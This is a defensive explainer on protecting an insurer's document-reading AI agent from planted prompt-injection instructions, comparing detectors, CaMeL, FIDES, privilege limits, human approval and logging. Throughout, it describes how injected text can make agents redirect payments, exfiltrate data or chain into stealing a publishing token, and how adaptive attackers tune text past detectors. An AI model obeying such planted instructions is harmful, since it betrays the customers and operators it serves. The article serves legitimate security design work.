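A detector is usually a smaller model that reads a file and estimates how likely it is to contain a planted instruction. The operator sets a threshold, and the software flags any file that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless files.

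Suppose that ten of the insurer's 100,000 monthly claims contain a planted instruction, and that its detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless claims. These would be good rates, but because nearly all claims are harmless, the detector would still flag about 1,000 harmless claims a month and only nine or ten that contain a planted instruction.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
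|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile claims | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless claims | About 1,000 | About 98,990 | 99,990 |

The share of alerts that are genuine is

*rt* / (*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*),

where *r* is the share of files that are hostile, *t* is the share of hostile files the detector catches and *f* is the share of harmless files it wrongly flags. With *r* = 0.0001, *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.01, the answer is 0.94%. A claims handler who opens a flagged file will find nothing wrong more than 99 times out of 100.

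The insurer probably has time to review the alerts. At three minutes each, 1,000 alerts take 50 hours a month, while reviewing every payment draft at that speed would take 5,000 hours. Keeping reviewers attentive is harder, because they see about 105 false alarms for every real attack. For half of the alerts to be genuine, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless claim in 10,500.

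Automatically rejecting flagged claims would save that time but would turn about 1,000 honest customers away each month.

The detector also misses some attacks. If each hostile claim has an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of the ten does is

1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 40%.

Ten copies of one text would behave more like a single attempt, with about a 5% chance that all ten get through.

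These calculations assume that the detector catches 95% of the attacks the insurer receives. An attacker who can test a text against the same detector might revise it until it passes, so the detection rate for that person's claims could be close to zero. False alarms would stay the same, because honest customers' files have not changed. The insurer would still review 1,000 alerts a month, but the attacker's claim would not be among them.

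Using both defences helps, because an attack that passes the detector still has to fool the model. If their failures were independent, an attack with a 5% chance of passing the detector and a 1% chance of fooling the model would have a 0.05% chance of doing both. But attackers can look for text that does both, and wording it like an ordinary business note may help with each. In the Opus 4.6 computer-use tests, adding safeguards lowered the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a useful reduction but far smaller than multiplying two small probabilities would suggest.

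### Falling rates and the risk that remains

Developers have good evidence that models are getting better at resisting planted instructions. On the same set of Gray Swan attacks, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In coding, the attack success rate per attempt was about a fifth as high for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8. The latest models are also tested against stronger attackers than the defences published in 2024 and 2025 originally were, so easy tests can't explain all of the improvement. For an insurer that mostly receives crude or accidental instructions, a better model would prevent many of the remaining errors.

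The NCSC's position is that some risk will always remain, and the results since David C's article are consistent with it. Each new model has lowered some of the attack success rates, but determined attackers have still found texts that work.

Developers mostly agree that training alone is not enough. Google DeepMind says that resisting indirect prompt injection will require "defenses in depth", with protection at every layer of a system (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Google also warns that adaptive attacks can make basic defences ineffective (The Hacker News, 2025).

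For operators, the important disagreement is over how much privilege a low success rate justifies. If the insurer replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra and changed nothing else, the average rate in OpenAI's tests implies that its expected losses from planted instructions would fall by a factor of about 18. But if the insurer then felt safe raising the agent's payment limit from $5,000 to $100,000, the largest loss from one successful attack would rise by a factor of 20.

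## Which system designs keep an injected instruction from taking effect?

It is safer to assume that a model will sometimes follow a planted instruction, and to build the surrounding software so that the model can do little harm when it does. An insurer that raises its agent's payment limit because a new model has a low attack success rate is instead relying on the model to keep resisting attacks. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out the principle behind the safer approach. Once a model has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings.

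The insurer's agent breaks this rule because, after reading a claim, it searches the policy records and drafts a payment with the claimant's words still in its prompt. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model, so they propose six patterns for agents with narrower jobs.

### Six patterns

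Several of the patterns divide the work between two kinds of model. A quarantined model reads untrusted content, but it has no tools and can return only limited output. A privileged model can call tools but never reads untrusted content.

| Pattern | How it works | What a planted instruction can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, because the model doesn't read them |
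| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate quarantined model reads each file and returns a limited answer, and a further step combines the answers | Falsify the answer for its own file |
| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and calls tools. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text, and its answers go into named variables that the privileged model can pass on but not open | Falsify what is in the variables |
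| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program, which calls the tools and any quarantined models | Falsify the values the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The software deletes the user's request from the prompt once the model has acted on it | Influence the step before the deletion |

Committing to a list of tools gives little protection if the tools are too flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that tidies a user's files and has committed to using only a search command and a move command. A planted instruction could still make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

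### One model call per claim

Map-reduce suits bulk files best because a "map" step processes each file separately before a "reduce" step combines the results. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A quarantined model reads each file on its own and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file wrongly included, but could have done the same by sending a fake invoice. The file can't make the agent open other files or email anyone else.

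The insurer could rebuild its pipeline the same way. For each claim, the software makes one quarantined model call to read it and fill in a short form. Ordinary software then checks the form, looks up the policy and calculates a draft payment. This combining step never receives the claimant's text. The table shows a possible form.

| Field | What the software accepts | Worst a planted instruction can do |
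|---|---|---|
| Policy number | Only the number belonging to the customer who uploaded the claim | Get the claim rejected |
| Date of damage | A date in the past three years | Move the damage to a date when the policy was in force |
| Cause | One of 12 listed causes | Replace an excluded cause with a covered one |
| Amount claimed | A whole number of dollars up to 50,000 | Inflate the claim up to the limit |
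| Injury reported | Yes or no | Send the claim to the wrong team |
| Description | Up to 500 characters of text | Pass an instruction to whatever model reads it next |

The form has no field for a bank account. The software takes the account number from the policy record, so a planted instruction can't redirect the payment as it could in the original pipeline.

In every row except the last, the damage is limited to one claim, and a dishonest customer could cause most of it by lying on the form. That comparison doesn't cover an honest customer whose garage sent an estimate containing a planted instruction. Such an instruction can also produce a value that isn't on the visible page, so a handler who checks the form against the page has a good chance of catching it.

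Software has to enforce the output format, since a planted instruction could make the model ignore a request for a number. Many model suppliers offer constrained decoding, which limits the model at each step to tokens that fit the required format.

### Why numbers are safer than sentences

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which a quarantined model can pass only four types of data to a privileged one: whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes/no values and choices from a list the developer wrote. None of these can express a new instruction. The design also caps the length of any list of values, because a long enough series of harmless values could encode a message.

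The insurer's fields differ widely in how much information they can carry. A field with *n* possible values can carry at most log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits, which is 1 bit for the injury field, 3.6 for the cause, 10.1 for the date and 15.6 for the amount. The policy number adds nothing, because only one value passes the check. Together, these fields can carry about 30 bits, less than five characters of ordinary text. The 500-character description can carry about 3,300 bits if each character can be any of 95 letters, digits and symbols.

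Jacob and colleagues tried their method on agents that shop online, schedule meetings and fix software bugs. Attack success fell to zero in all three cases, as the design guarantees. The shopping agent's quarantined model gave each customer review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for how relevant it was. The software took the median of each score, so one malicious review among many could barely change the result. An insurer estimating typical repair costs from many claims could use medians for the same reason.

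The bug-fixing design has to handle reports from strangers, as Cline's bot did. Its quarantined agent can run commands, but only on an isolated copy of the code. This agent reads the bug report and passes on numbers and choices from fixed lists, such as the type of bug and the lines of code involved. The privileged agent that writes the final fix starts from a clean copy of the code and never sees the report. A planted instruction could still make the quarantined agent run harmful commands, so the protection would fail if the two agents shared something like Cline's build cache.

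### What happens if the form has a description field

Claims handlers would probably also want a short description. If the insurer adds that field and gives the completed form to a second model that drafts payments, the protection largely disappears. The quarantined model could copy a planted instruction into the description, where the second model, which has access to tools, would read it.

A character limit makes it harder for an injected instruction to get through but doesn't rule it out. For a coding assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest converting outside documentation into a strict format with method names of at most 30 characters. They say an injection is unlikely to survive this conversion, a weaker claim than Jacob and colleagues can make for a yes/no value.

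The insurer can keep the description if no model with tools reads it. The software would store it and show it only to the handler, as plain text, so it can't contain a working link like the ones in earlier data leaks. The description could still mislead the handler. If the payment step needs a fact from the description, the developer should add a field for that fact.

### How CaMeL runs a request

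The form works because the developer knows in advance what every claim needs. A handler might also want an assistant for requests the developer didn't anticipate, such as "Email the regional manager a summary of this week's flood claims." CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in March 2025, is designed for such requests. Willison, who had proposed the dual LLM pattern two years earlier, said the CaMeL paper was the first he had seen with a credible solution to some of the prompt injection problems in agents.

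Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. Applied to the handler's request, the steps would be:

1. The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short Python program that searches for the claims, has a quarantined model summarise them and emails the summary to the regional manager.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that carries out the program, runs the search. It stores the claims in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
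3. The quarantined model reads the claims and returns a summary, which the interpreter stores in another variable.
4. The interpreter records that the summary came from those claims and keeps track of who may read them.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the insurer's security rules. One rule might be that a recipient must have permission to read every claim behind the summary. If the manager lacks that permission, the interpreter blocks the email.

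Suppose one of the claims contains an instruction to send the data to an outside address. The instruction might cause the quarantined model to write a strange summary, but that model has no email tool. The privileged model wrote the program before anyone opened the claim, so the instruction can't add a second email to the one the program sends to the manager.

Steps 1 to 3 protect the choice of actions, and the rules in step 5 protect the data that goes into those actions. An operator can run CaMeL without any rules, as several researchers have done in tests, but then it protects only the choice of actions.

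### How many tasks CaMeL completes

Writing the whole program in advance is difficult because the privileged model has to write code that handles the search results before it has seen any. It therefore needs an exact description of their format. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add such descriptions to every tool before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

Published results on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks vary widely. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reprints earlier CaMeL figures for the benchmark's four simulated settings. Weighted by the number of tasks in each setting, these average about 74% of tasks completed with OpenAI's o4-mini-high and 42% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests without CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 78%. The two Gemini figures come from separate experiments, so the 36-point gap is only a rough measure of how much CaMeL reduces task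 completion. In the reprinted results, one of 1,926 attacks succeeded.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a worse trade-off for an adapted version of CaMeL's released code. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. The design that *SecureClaw* proposes completed 59, with a low but nonzero attack success rate.

Security rules can account for much of the downside of these designs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested CaMeL with newer models on the benchmark's 21 tasks in Slack, a workplace chat app.

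| Model | Completed without rules | Completed with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 |

The rules stopped about two-thirds of the tasks that CaMeL could otherwise complete. Better models had little effect on this, because they can write better programs but can't change which actions the rules forbid.

Planning seems to reduce task completion less with better models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without rules on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which one agent delegates professional work to four others. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

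### Labels in FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES keeps more of the flexibility of an ordinary agent. Its planner chooses one step at a time, and software labels all the data the agent handles. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*).

When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was. Only people who could read both pieces may read the result. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, then for an item *z* made from *x* and *y*,

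*R*(*z*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

Suppose the claims team and the customer may read a policy record, while the claims team, the customer and the garage may read a repair estimate. Only the claims team and the customer may then read a summary of both. The summary is also untrusted, because the garage wrote the estimate.

Software checks these labels before each tool call. One rule allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data. Another allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Under these rules, the agent couldn't draft a payment after reading the garage's estimate, and it couldn't email the summary to the garage.

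FIDES puts untrusted data into variables and shows the planner only their names. If the planner read every untrusted file directly, its context would become untrusted and the agent would soon be unable to do anything important. When the planner needs a fact from a variable, it can query a quarantined model, which answers in a limited format. The answer's label also records this format, so an operator could let a yes/no answer influence an action while blocking free text from the same file. Unlike CaMeL's planner, the FIDES planner can also open a variable and read everything in it, but its context then becomes untrusted and the rules restrict what it does next.

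Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. Without rules, an ordinary agent followed 152 planted instructions and FIDES followed 21. Adding rules stopped every attack on all the designs, including the ordinary agent. The advantage of FIDES over an ordinary agent with rules is therefore that it can still complete more tasks.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
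|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse on the travel tasks because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. The rules barely affected these tasks. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of them.

The perfect security score depended on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, but an insurer has no list of the fields attackers will use. If its developers marked the notes in a policy record as trusted, forgetting that customers can write in them, FIDES would let an instruction planted in those notes trigger a payment.

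### Asking people less often

When a rule blocks an action, the agent can ask a person to approve it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this makes the usual comparisons unfair to designs such as CaMeL and FIDES. Those comparisons count only the tasks that the protected agent finishes alone, but the unprotected agent used as the baseline would need frequent approvals in real use. Kolluri and colleagues therefore also count how many approvals an agent needs.

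Prudentia builds on FIDES. It gives the planner the labels and rules so that the planner can avoid steps that would need approval. The agent can also ask a person to endorse a file as trustworthy. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES.

Endorsement is risky for files from strangers, however, because the extracted text can differ from what the handler sees on the page. A handler who endorses a harmless-looking estimate could also endorse an instruction hidden in white text. The insurer should reserve endorsement for files from its own staff, or at least show the handler the exact text the model will receive.

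*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, November 2026) is a prototype that extends labels to agents that run commands on a computer. Because a command's effects are hard to predict, Flowsh monitors the command while it runs, records which files it opens and which servers it contacts, and then combines the labels. It holds any file changes in a separate layer until they pass the rules or a person approves them. It has to check network requests before they leave, because data can't be retrieved once it reaches an outside server.

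Flowsh also stores labels with the files. If one job reads an untrusted claim and saves a summary, a job that opens the summary weeks later will still treat it as untrusted. A pipeline that reuses text needs this record of sources, but the labels are coarse. A command that opens a file counts as having read all of it, and all data from one website gets the same label.

Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe.

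| Tasks | Reduction in approvals per completed task | Fall in task completion |
|---|---|---|
| 17 office-style tasks | 5.8 times fewer | 7.9 percentage points |
| Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks | 22.5 times fewer | 9.7 percentage points |

In a separate test, none of the 19 attacks without approvals succeeded, even when the researchers assumed that the attacker fully controlled the model's output after the injection.

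Users should also review each request more carefully when there are fewer of them. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate.

Companies have started to apply the principle behind CaMeL and FIDES in products. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft moved control of its Azure SRE Agent out of the model and into the software that runs it. An operator can apply this principle without labels or a quarantined model.

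### Several protected agents can make an unprotected system

If an insurer buys a claims agent and a messaging agent that both use CaMeL, the combination may still be unsafe. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with a system of three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2. They asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, another coordinated the work and a third sent messages. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

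The first two agents followed their original programs. But the coordinator then included the summary in a request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent trusted the whole request because the coordinator was its user, and its privileged model wrote a program with an extra email to the attacker. No agent had broken CaMeL's rules. The failure came from passing free text between agents, as it would with the insurer's description field.

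Multi-CaMeL splits each request into two parts. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the instruction, while any data from tools travels separately in variables that model can't read. The interpreter blocks a request that mixes the two. The design was tested on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, using 949 attacks on each model in each setup.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
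|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These attacks were not very demanding, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them on its own. Multi-CaMeL's design is a better reason to trust it, because its interpreter blocks the route that every successful attack on the individual CaMeL agents had used. Multi-CaMeL lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

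### What the guarantees leave open

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses the dual LLM pattern mathematically and finds that an injection can't add a tool call but can cause a wrong answer, which the program then uses. If a planted instruction changes the date of damage, the insurer's software will follow every step correctly and still calculate a payment for a claim it should have refused. Jacob and colleagues explicitly leave false inputs outside their threat model.

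A planted instruction can also affect which of the program's existing branches runs. If the insurer's program pays small claims automatically and sends large ones to a handler, an instruction that lowers the stated amount could help a claim avoid review. So the developer has to make every branch safe even for claims that don't belong there.

Private data can also leak through permitted actions. In one example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, a quarantined model copies private notes into a reply, which the program then sends as planned. Labels on the reply can stop this. In another example, the program does one of two things depending on the model's answer, and a planted instruction makes that answer match a private fact. The attacker can learn the fact by observing what the program does, even though the program never sends it. Labels that follow only the data would miss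 this leak. FIDES has the same limitation, and Costa and colleagues accept it because preventing all such leaks would block nearly every visible action after the agent had read anything private.

The insurer can avoid most of this problem by limiting what the quarantined model can read. In the map-reduce design, that model reads one customer's claim and no policy records, so an instruction in the claim can't make it reveal anyone else's details.

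Labels also don't prevent a model's own mistakes. In one of Costa and colleagues' banking tests, the agent was supposed to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged a large payment suspicious from the amount alone, without reading the untrusted subject line, and changed the password. The labels correctly allowed the change, because no untrusted text had affected the decision.

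*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that the rigid split between two models in CaMeL and FIDES limits what they can cover, and that neither gives a sound guarantee for agents that write and run arbitrary code. All these designs assume that an attacker can't tamper with the software enforcing them. If a malicious PDF takes over an extractor on the same computer as the interpreter, the labels and rules may no longer offer any protection.

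### Why fixed steps suit these designs

Much of the lost usefulness comes from tasks whose next step depends on what an untrusted file says. Costa and colleagues define the distinction precisely. For each possible set of data *d*, let *A*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that would complete the task. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data:

⋂<sub>*d*</sub> *A*(*d*) ≠ ∅.

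Sending a colleague the three latest emails is data-independent, because the steps are the same whatever the emails contain. Completing today's to-do list is data-dependent, because the steps are determined by what is on the list. Costa and colleagues count 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks as data-dependent, compared with about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks. Some of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES is meant to block those tasks, since a planted instruction would look the same as a legitimate one.

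*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes the same conflict in agents that operate a computer through its screen. The guarantee holds only if the quarantined model has no control over which steps come next. But when the next step depends on untrusted content, the privileged model can't choose that step without reading the content, which would break the separation.

An ingestion pipeline mostly avoids this conflict because it follows the same steps for every claim. It reads the file, looks up the policy, checks the cover and drafts a payment. Motor and flood claims may need different checks, but a developer can write both versions in advance and let the quarantined model choose one from a list. No privileged model has to write a new program for each request, so the planning failures that lowered CaMeL's scores don't arise. Developers can also test the program on thousands of old claims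 before using it, which isn't possible when a model writes a new one for each request.

Some claims won't fit the form, so the list of causes needs an "other" option. The software should send claims marked "other" to a person instead of to a more flexible agent with more tools. If 5% of claims are marked this way, staff will have 5,000 a month to handle. A sender could plant an instruction to make the model choose "other", but that would only send the file to a person.

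## Which permissions should such a pipeline have, and which should it lose?

A planted instruction can only use the permissions a pipeline already has. Even a well-separated design includes software that holds passwords, opens network connections and writes to storage, so the operator has to decide what each part may do. David C quotes a rule that came out of an exchange on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from a party, it should have no more privileges than that party has.

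A claimant can't read other customers' policies or approve payments, so under this rule a model that is reading a claim shouldn't be able to either. Many claims have several authors. If *P*<sub>i</sub> is the set of things that author *i* may do, the model's privileges *M* should satisfy

*M* ⊆ *P*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *P*<sub>2</sub> ∩ … ∩ *P*<sub>n</sub>.

The garage that wrote the repair estimate has no right to read the customer's insurance policy, so a model that reads the estimate shouldn't have access to the policy either, even though the customer does.

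### Three rules compared

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can easily trick an agent that has all three into sending out the data. Willison listed 17 cases of this attack in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others. The suppliers had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data left. But an operator who combines tools from several suppliers has to check the combination, because no single supplier can.

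Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Meta says that until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state (alter something outside the prompt, such as a customer record) or communicate externally. If a job needs all three, the agent must have human supervision or another reliable check.

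The table applies the three rules to some unsupervised agents.

| What the agent can do | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Privilege rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read one claim and fill in a form | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Read a claim, search every policy and report only to a handler | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Read a claim, search every policy and change the bank details on any of them | Pass | Fail | Fail |
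| Sort public bug reports and run commands, with no private data in reach | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Read a customer's letter and policy, and email that customer a reply | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The agent that can change bank details passes the trifecta test because it can't send anything out. But a garage could plant an instruction that puts its own account number on a customer's policy, and Meta's Rule of Two covers this attack. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) accepted that the trifecta covers only data theft and praised the rule for including changes of state.

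Willison then found a gap in Meta's rule too. Its diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as "safe", but he objected that the two together can cause harm without any private data. Meta has since relabelled the diagram and describes the rule as a minimum bar.

The Cline attack shows why the objection matters. Apart from the agent's access to the Claude API key, the bug-report job and the nightly release job would each have passed the Rule of Two on its own, but the shared cache linked them into a chain with all three properties. An operator should count the properties across everything that shares storage, even if Meta's rule counts them per session.

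The privilege rule would have ruled out Cline's agent, because a stranger who files a bug report has no right to run commands on Cline's build computers. It can also be more permissive than the other two. If a customer plants an instruction in a letter, an agent that can read only that customer's policy and write only to that customer can't leak anyone else's data. The privilege rule is therefore the best guide to what a model should be able to access, and the other two are useful quick checks when someone proposes adding a tool.

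### Six limits and what each one stops

Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task needs. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, calls strict adherence to this principle critical for agents.

For the insurer, the most valuable limit is to let the search tool read only the policy of the customer who uploaded the claim. If the tool accepts any policy number, one successful planted instruction could expose every customer. The software has to take the policy number from the customer's login, because a planted instruction could change a number supplied by the model.

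Short-lived credentials (the passwords, keys or tokens that a program uses to prove it has permission) limit what a thief can do later. The six agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete. Staff at Cline deleted the wrong token, and automatic expiry would not have depended on them to find the right one.

However, expiry does not prevent misuse during the job. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take. The software should therefore check permission at every call. If it checks only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an outdated approval.

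An allow-list restricts a pipeline's outgoing connections to named addresses. This matters because, as Willison notes, any web request can carry stolen data, even one that only loads an image. An allow-list stops data from going straight to an attacker's server, but data can still leak through a permitted site. In Aikido's test of Google's bug-report agent, the keys appeared in a report on GitHub, which the agent had to contact to do its job.

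The insurer's agent doesn't need to run commands, so the insurer should make sure it can't. An agent that can run commands can do anything the computer's permissions allow, including things no developer thought to list. Removing this ability also makes the other limits easier to enforce, because commands could otherwise read files or open connections without using the agent's approved tools.

A pipeline also shouldn't share a cache or other storage with more privileged jobs. Khan explains that on GitHub, an automated job can read and write the project's cache even if nobody has set it up to use caching. Leaving the cache out of the agent's settings is therefore not enough. The operator has to either stop privileged jobs from loading cached files or run the agent somewhere with separate storage.

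Caps on spending and volume limit the damage from a payload that works many times. Suppose the insurer automatically pays claims of up to $500, which normally costs it $200,000 a day. Without a cap, 1,000 copies of a successful payload could take $500,000. A daily cap of $250,000 would limit each day's loss to that amount, however many copies arrived. An attacker could still delay payment of honest claims by using up the cap, but the insurer could pay them later. A limit of 10 cents per file on model use would keep the monthly bill for 100,000 files to at most $10,000, even if some files were designed to keep the model running for hours.

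### The insurer's permissions before and after

The table shows how these limits would apply to the insurer's original agent if the insurer also adopted the map-reduce design, with one quarantined model call per claim.

| Permission | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Policy records | The agent can search any policy | Software fetches one customer's policy, and the model never sees it |
| Payments | The agent fills in the payee, account and amount | Software calculates the amount and takes the account from the policy record |
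| Credentials | One permanent login covers every claim | Each claim gets a key that expires when processing ends |
| Network | The pipeline can contact any address | It can contact only the model supplier and the claims database |
| Opening files | The extractor runs on a shared computer | The extractor runs in a disposable sandbox with no network access |
| Storage | Claim text and summaries enter the prompts for later claims | Software stores the completed form, and no later prompt includes it |
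| Volume | Processing and payments have no firm limit | Software limits time and cost per file, and total payments per day |

The limits in the last column all hold even if the model follows an attacker's instructions. David C recommends safeguards like these, which ordinary software enforces, over relying only on keeping malicious content away from the model. The insurer also needs someone to review these permissions whenever the pipeline changes. The six agencies describe a procurement agent that received broad access for convenience and whose permissions nobody checked after deployment. In their scenario, an attacker who takes over a minor tool the agent uses can then approve payments.

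### One change at each link of the Cline chain

Cline could have broken the chain at any of its six links. The table gives one sufficient change for each.

| Link in the chain | Change that would have broken it |
|---|---|
| A stranger's bug report reaches the agent | Let only trusted project members start the agent |
| The agent runs the stranger's code | Remove its ability to run commands |
| The code puts altered files in the build cache | Run the agent in a separate project with its own cache |
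| The nightly job runs the altered files | Stop jobs that hold publishing tokens from loading cached files |
| The stranger obtains the npm token | Use trusted publishing and keep no permanent token |
| The stranger publishes an official version | Publish test versions under a separate name, with a token that works only for that name |

Khan recommended removing the agent's ability to run commands or edit files, keeping the cache out of release jobs, and separating test releases from main ones. Without those abilities, the agent could still have read the code and replied to bug reports, which was most of its job. When Cline removed the agent, it also stopped using the cache in its publishing jobs.

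With trusted publishing, a registry such as npm accepts a release from a particular automated job, which proves its identity each time, so there is no permanent token to steal. The Hacker News reports that Plate advises software maintainers to turn on trusted publishing and disable older tokens. Disabling them is essential because an intruder can use a stolen token for as long as the registry accepts it. Even then, an intruder who could run code inside the nightly job might publish from there, so Cline would still have needed to remove the cache.

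### When a person should approve an action

Human approval works best when requests are rare, the possible damage is serious and the reviewer can see exactly what will happen. A request to change a customer's bank details meets these conditions if it shows the old account, the new account and the document that prompted the change. The reviewer can confirm the change by phoning the customer on a number already on file. The six agencies recommend that designers or operators decide which actions need approval. An agent that made this decision itself might follow a planted instruction to skip approval.

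Approval is a much weaker check when every claim requires it. If 70 of the insurer's 100,000 monthly payment drafts came from claims with a planted instruction, handlers would see about 1,400 ordinary drafts for each draft from such a claim. Most of these instructions would probably have no effect, so a handler could work for months without finding an altered payment. A handler who rarely finds one is likely to approve drafts quickly, and the agent's summary may give no reason to slow down.

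This exposes a weakness in the Rule of Two. An agent may have all three properties if a person supervises it, so the rule relies on human attention in the most dangerous cases. Meta acknowledges that users may blindly confirm warnings and that approval can be disruptive or ineffective for background processes. A pipeline that handles 100,000 files a month is a background process.

Willison reports that Anthropic has made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code on several plans, which means the software, rather than the user, decides whether most actions can go ahead. Users were approving about 93% of requests anyway, so this may not remove much protection, but it makes firm limits on what the agent can access more important.

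The insurer could ask for approval only when a draft exceeds $5,000 or the customer's bank details have changed recently. If 2% of drafts met either condition, handlers could spend ten minutes on each and finish in about 333 hours a month, instead of the 5,000 hours needed for a quick look at every draft. Attackers would try to stay below $5,000, so the insurer would still need the daily cap and a random sample of smaller payments.

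The agencies also suggest having several agents approve moderately risky actions, and adding a person for the riskiest. Extra agents add little protection if they all use the same model and read the same claim. A checking agent should receive only the proposed action and trusted records, so it never reads the claimant's words.

### Logs and alerts

David C recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes and every tool call. For each claim, the insurer should also record the model and software versions used. The log should link each action to the number of the claim that led to it, because otherwise it would show only that the insurer's own agent drafted a payment. The agencies warn that when an attacker acts through a trusted agent, the logs can look legitimate and delay detection.

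The agent must not be able to change these logs. The agencies recommend isolating agents, denying them write access to the logs, and holding any request to delete the logs until a person approves it. The logs would also contain medical letters and account numbers, so the insurer has to restrict who can read them and must delete them when it no longer needs them.

David C advises watching for failed tool calls. The model in the redesigned pipeline has no tools, so the equivalent is to watch for forms that fail a check, for example because they give another customer's policy number. Honest mistakes also cause failures. If they normally caused about 17 a day, independently of one another, an alert at 30 would produce few false alarms, except on days when something like a storm brought in many more claims.

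The alert would miss a carefully prepared file that worked the first time. The insurer could catch some of these files by also checking successful results. If twenty claims from the same garage all moved the date of damage into the insured period, each would pass the form's checks, but together they would look suspicious.

### Stopping and replaying a batch

An alert is most useful if staff can act before money leaves the company. The insurer could hold automatic payments until the end of each day and release them together. If an alert went off at noon, staff could stop the batch, cancel the pipeline's credentials and preserve the files and logs. The agencies recommend that systems stop and pass uncertain cases to a person by default, and automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

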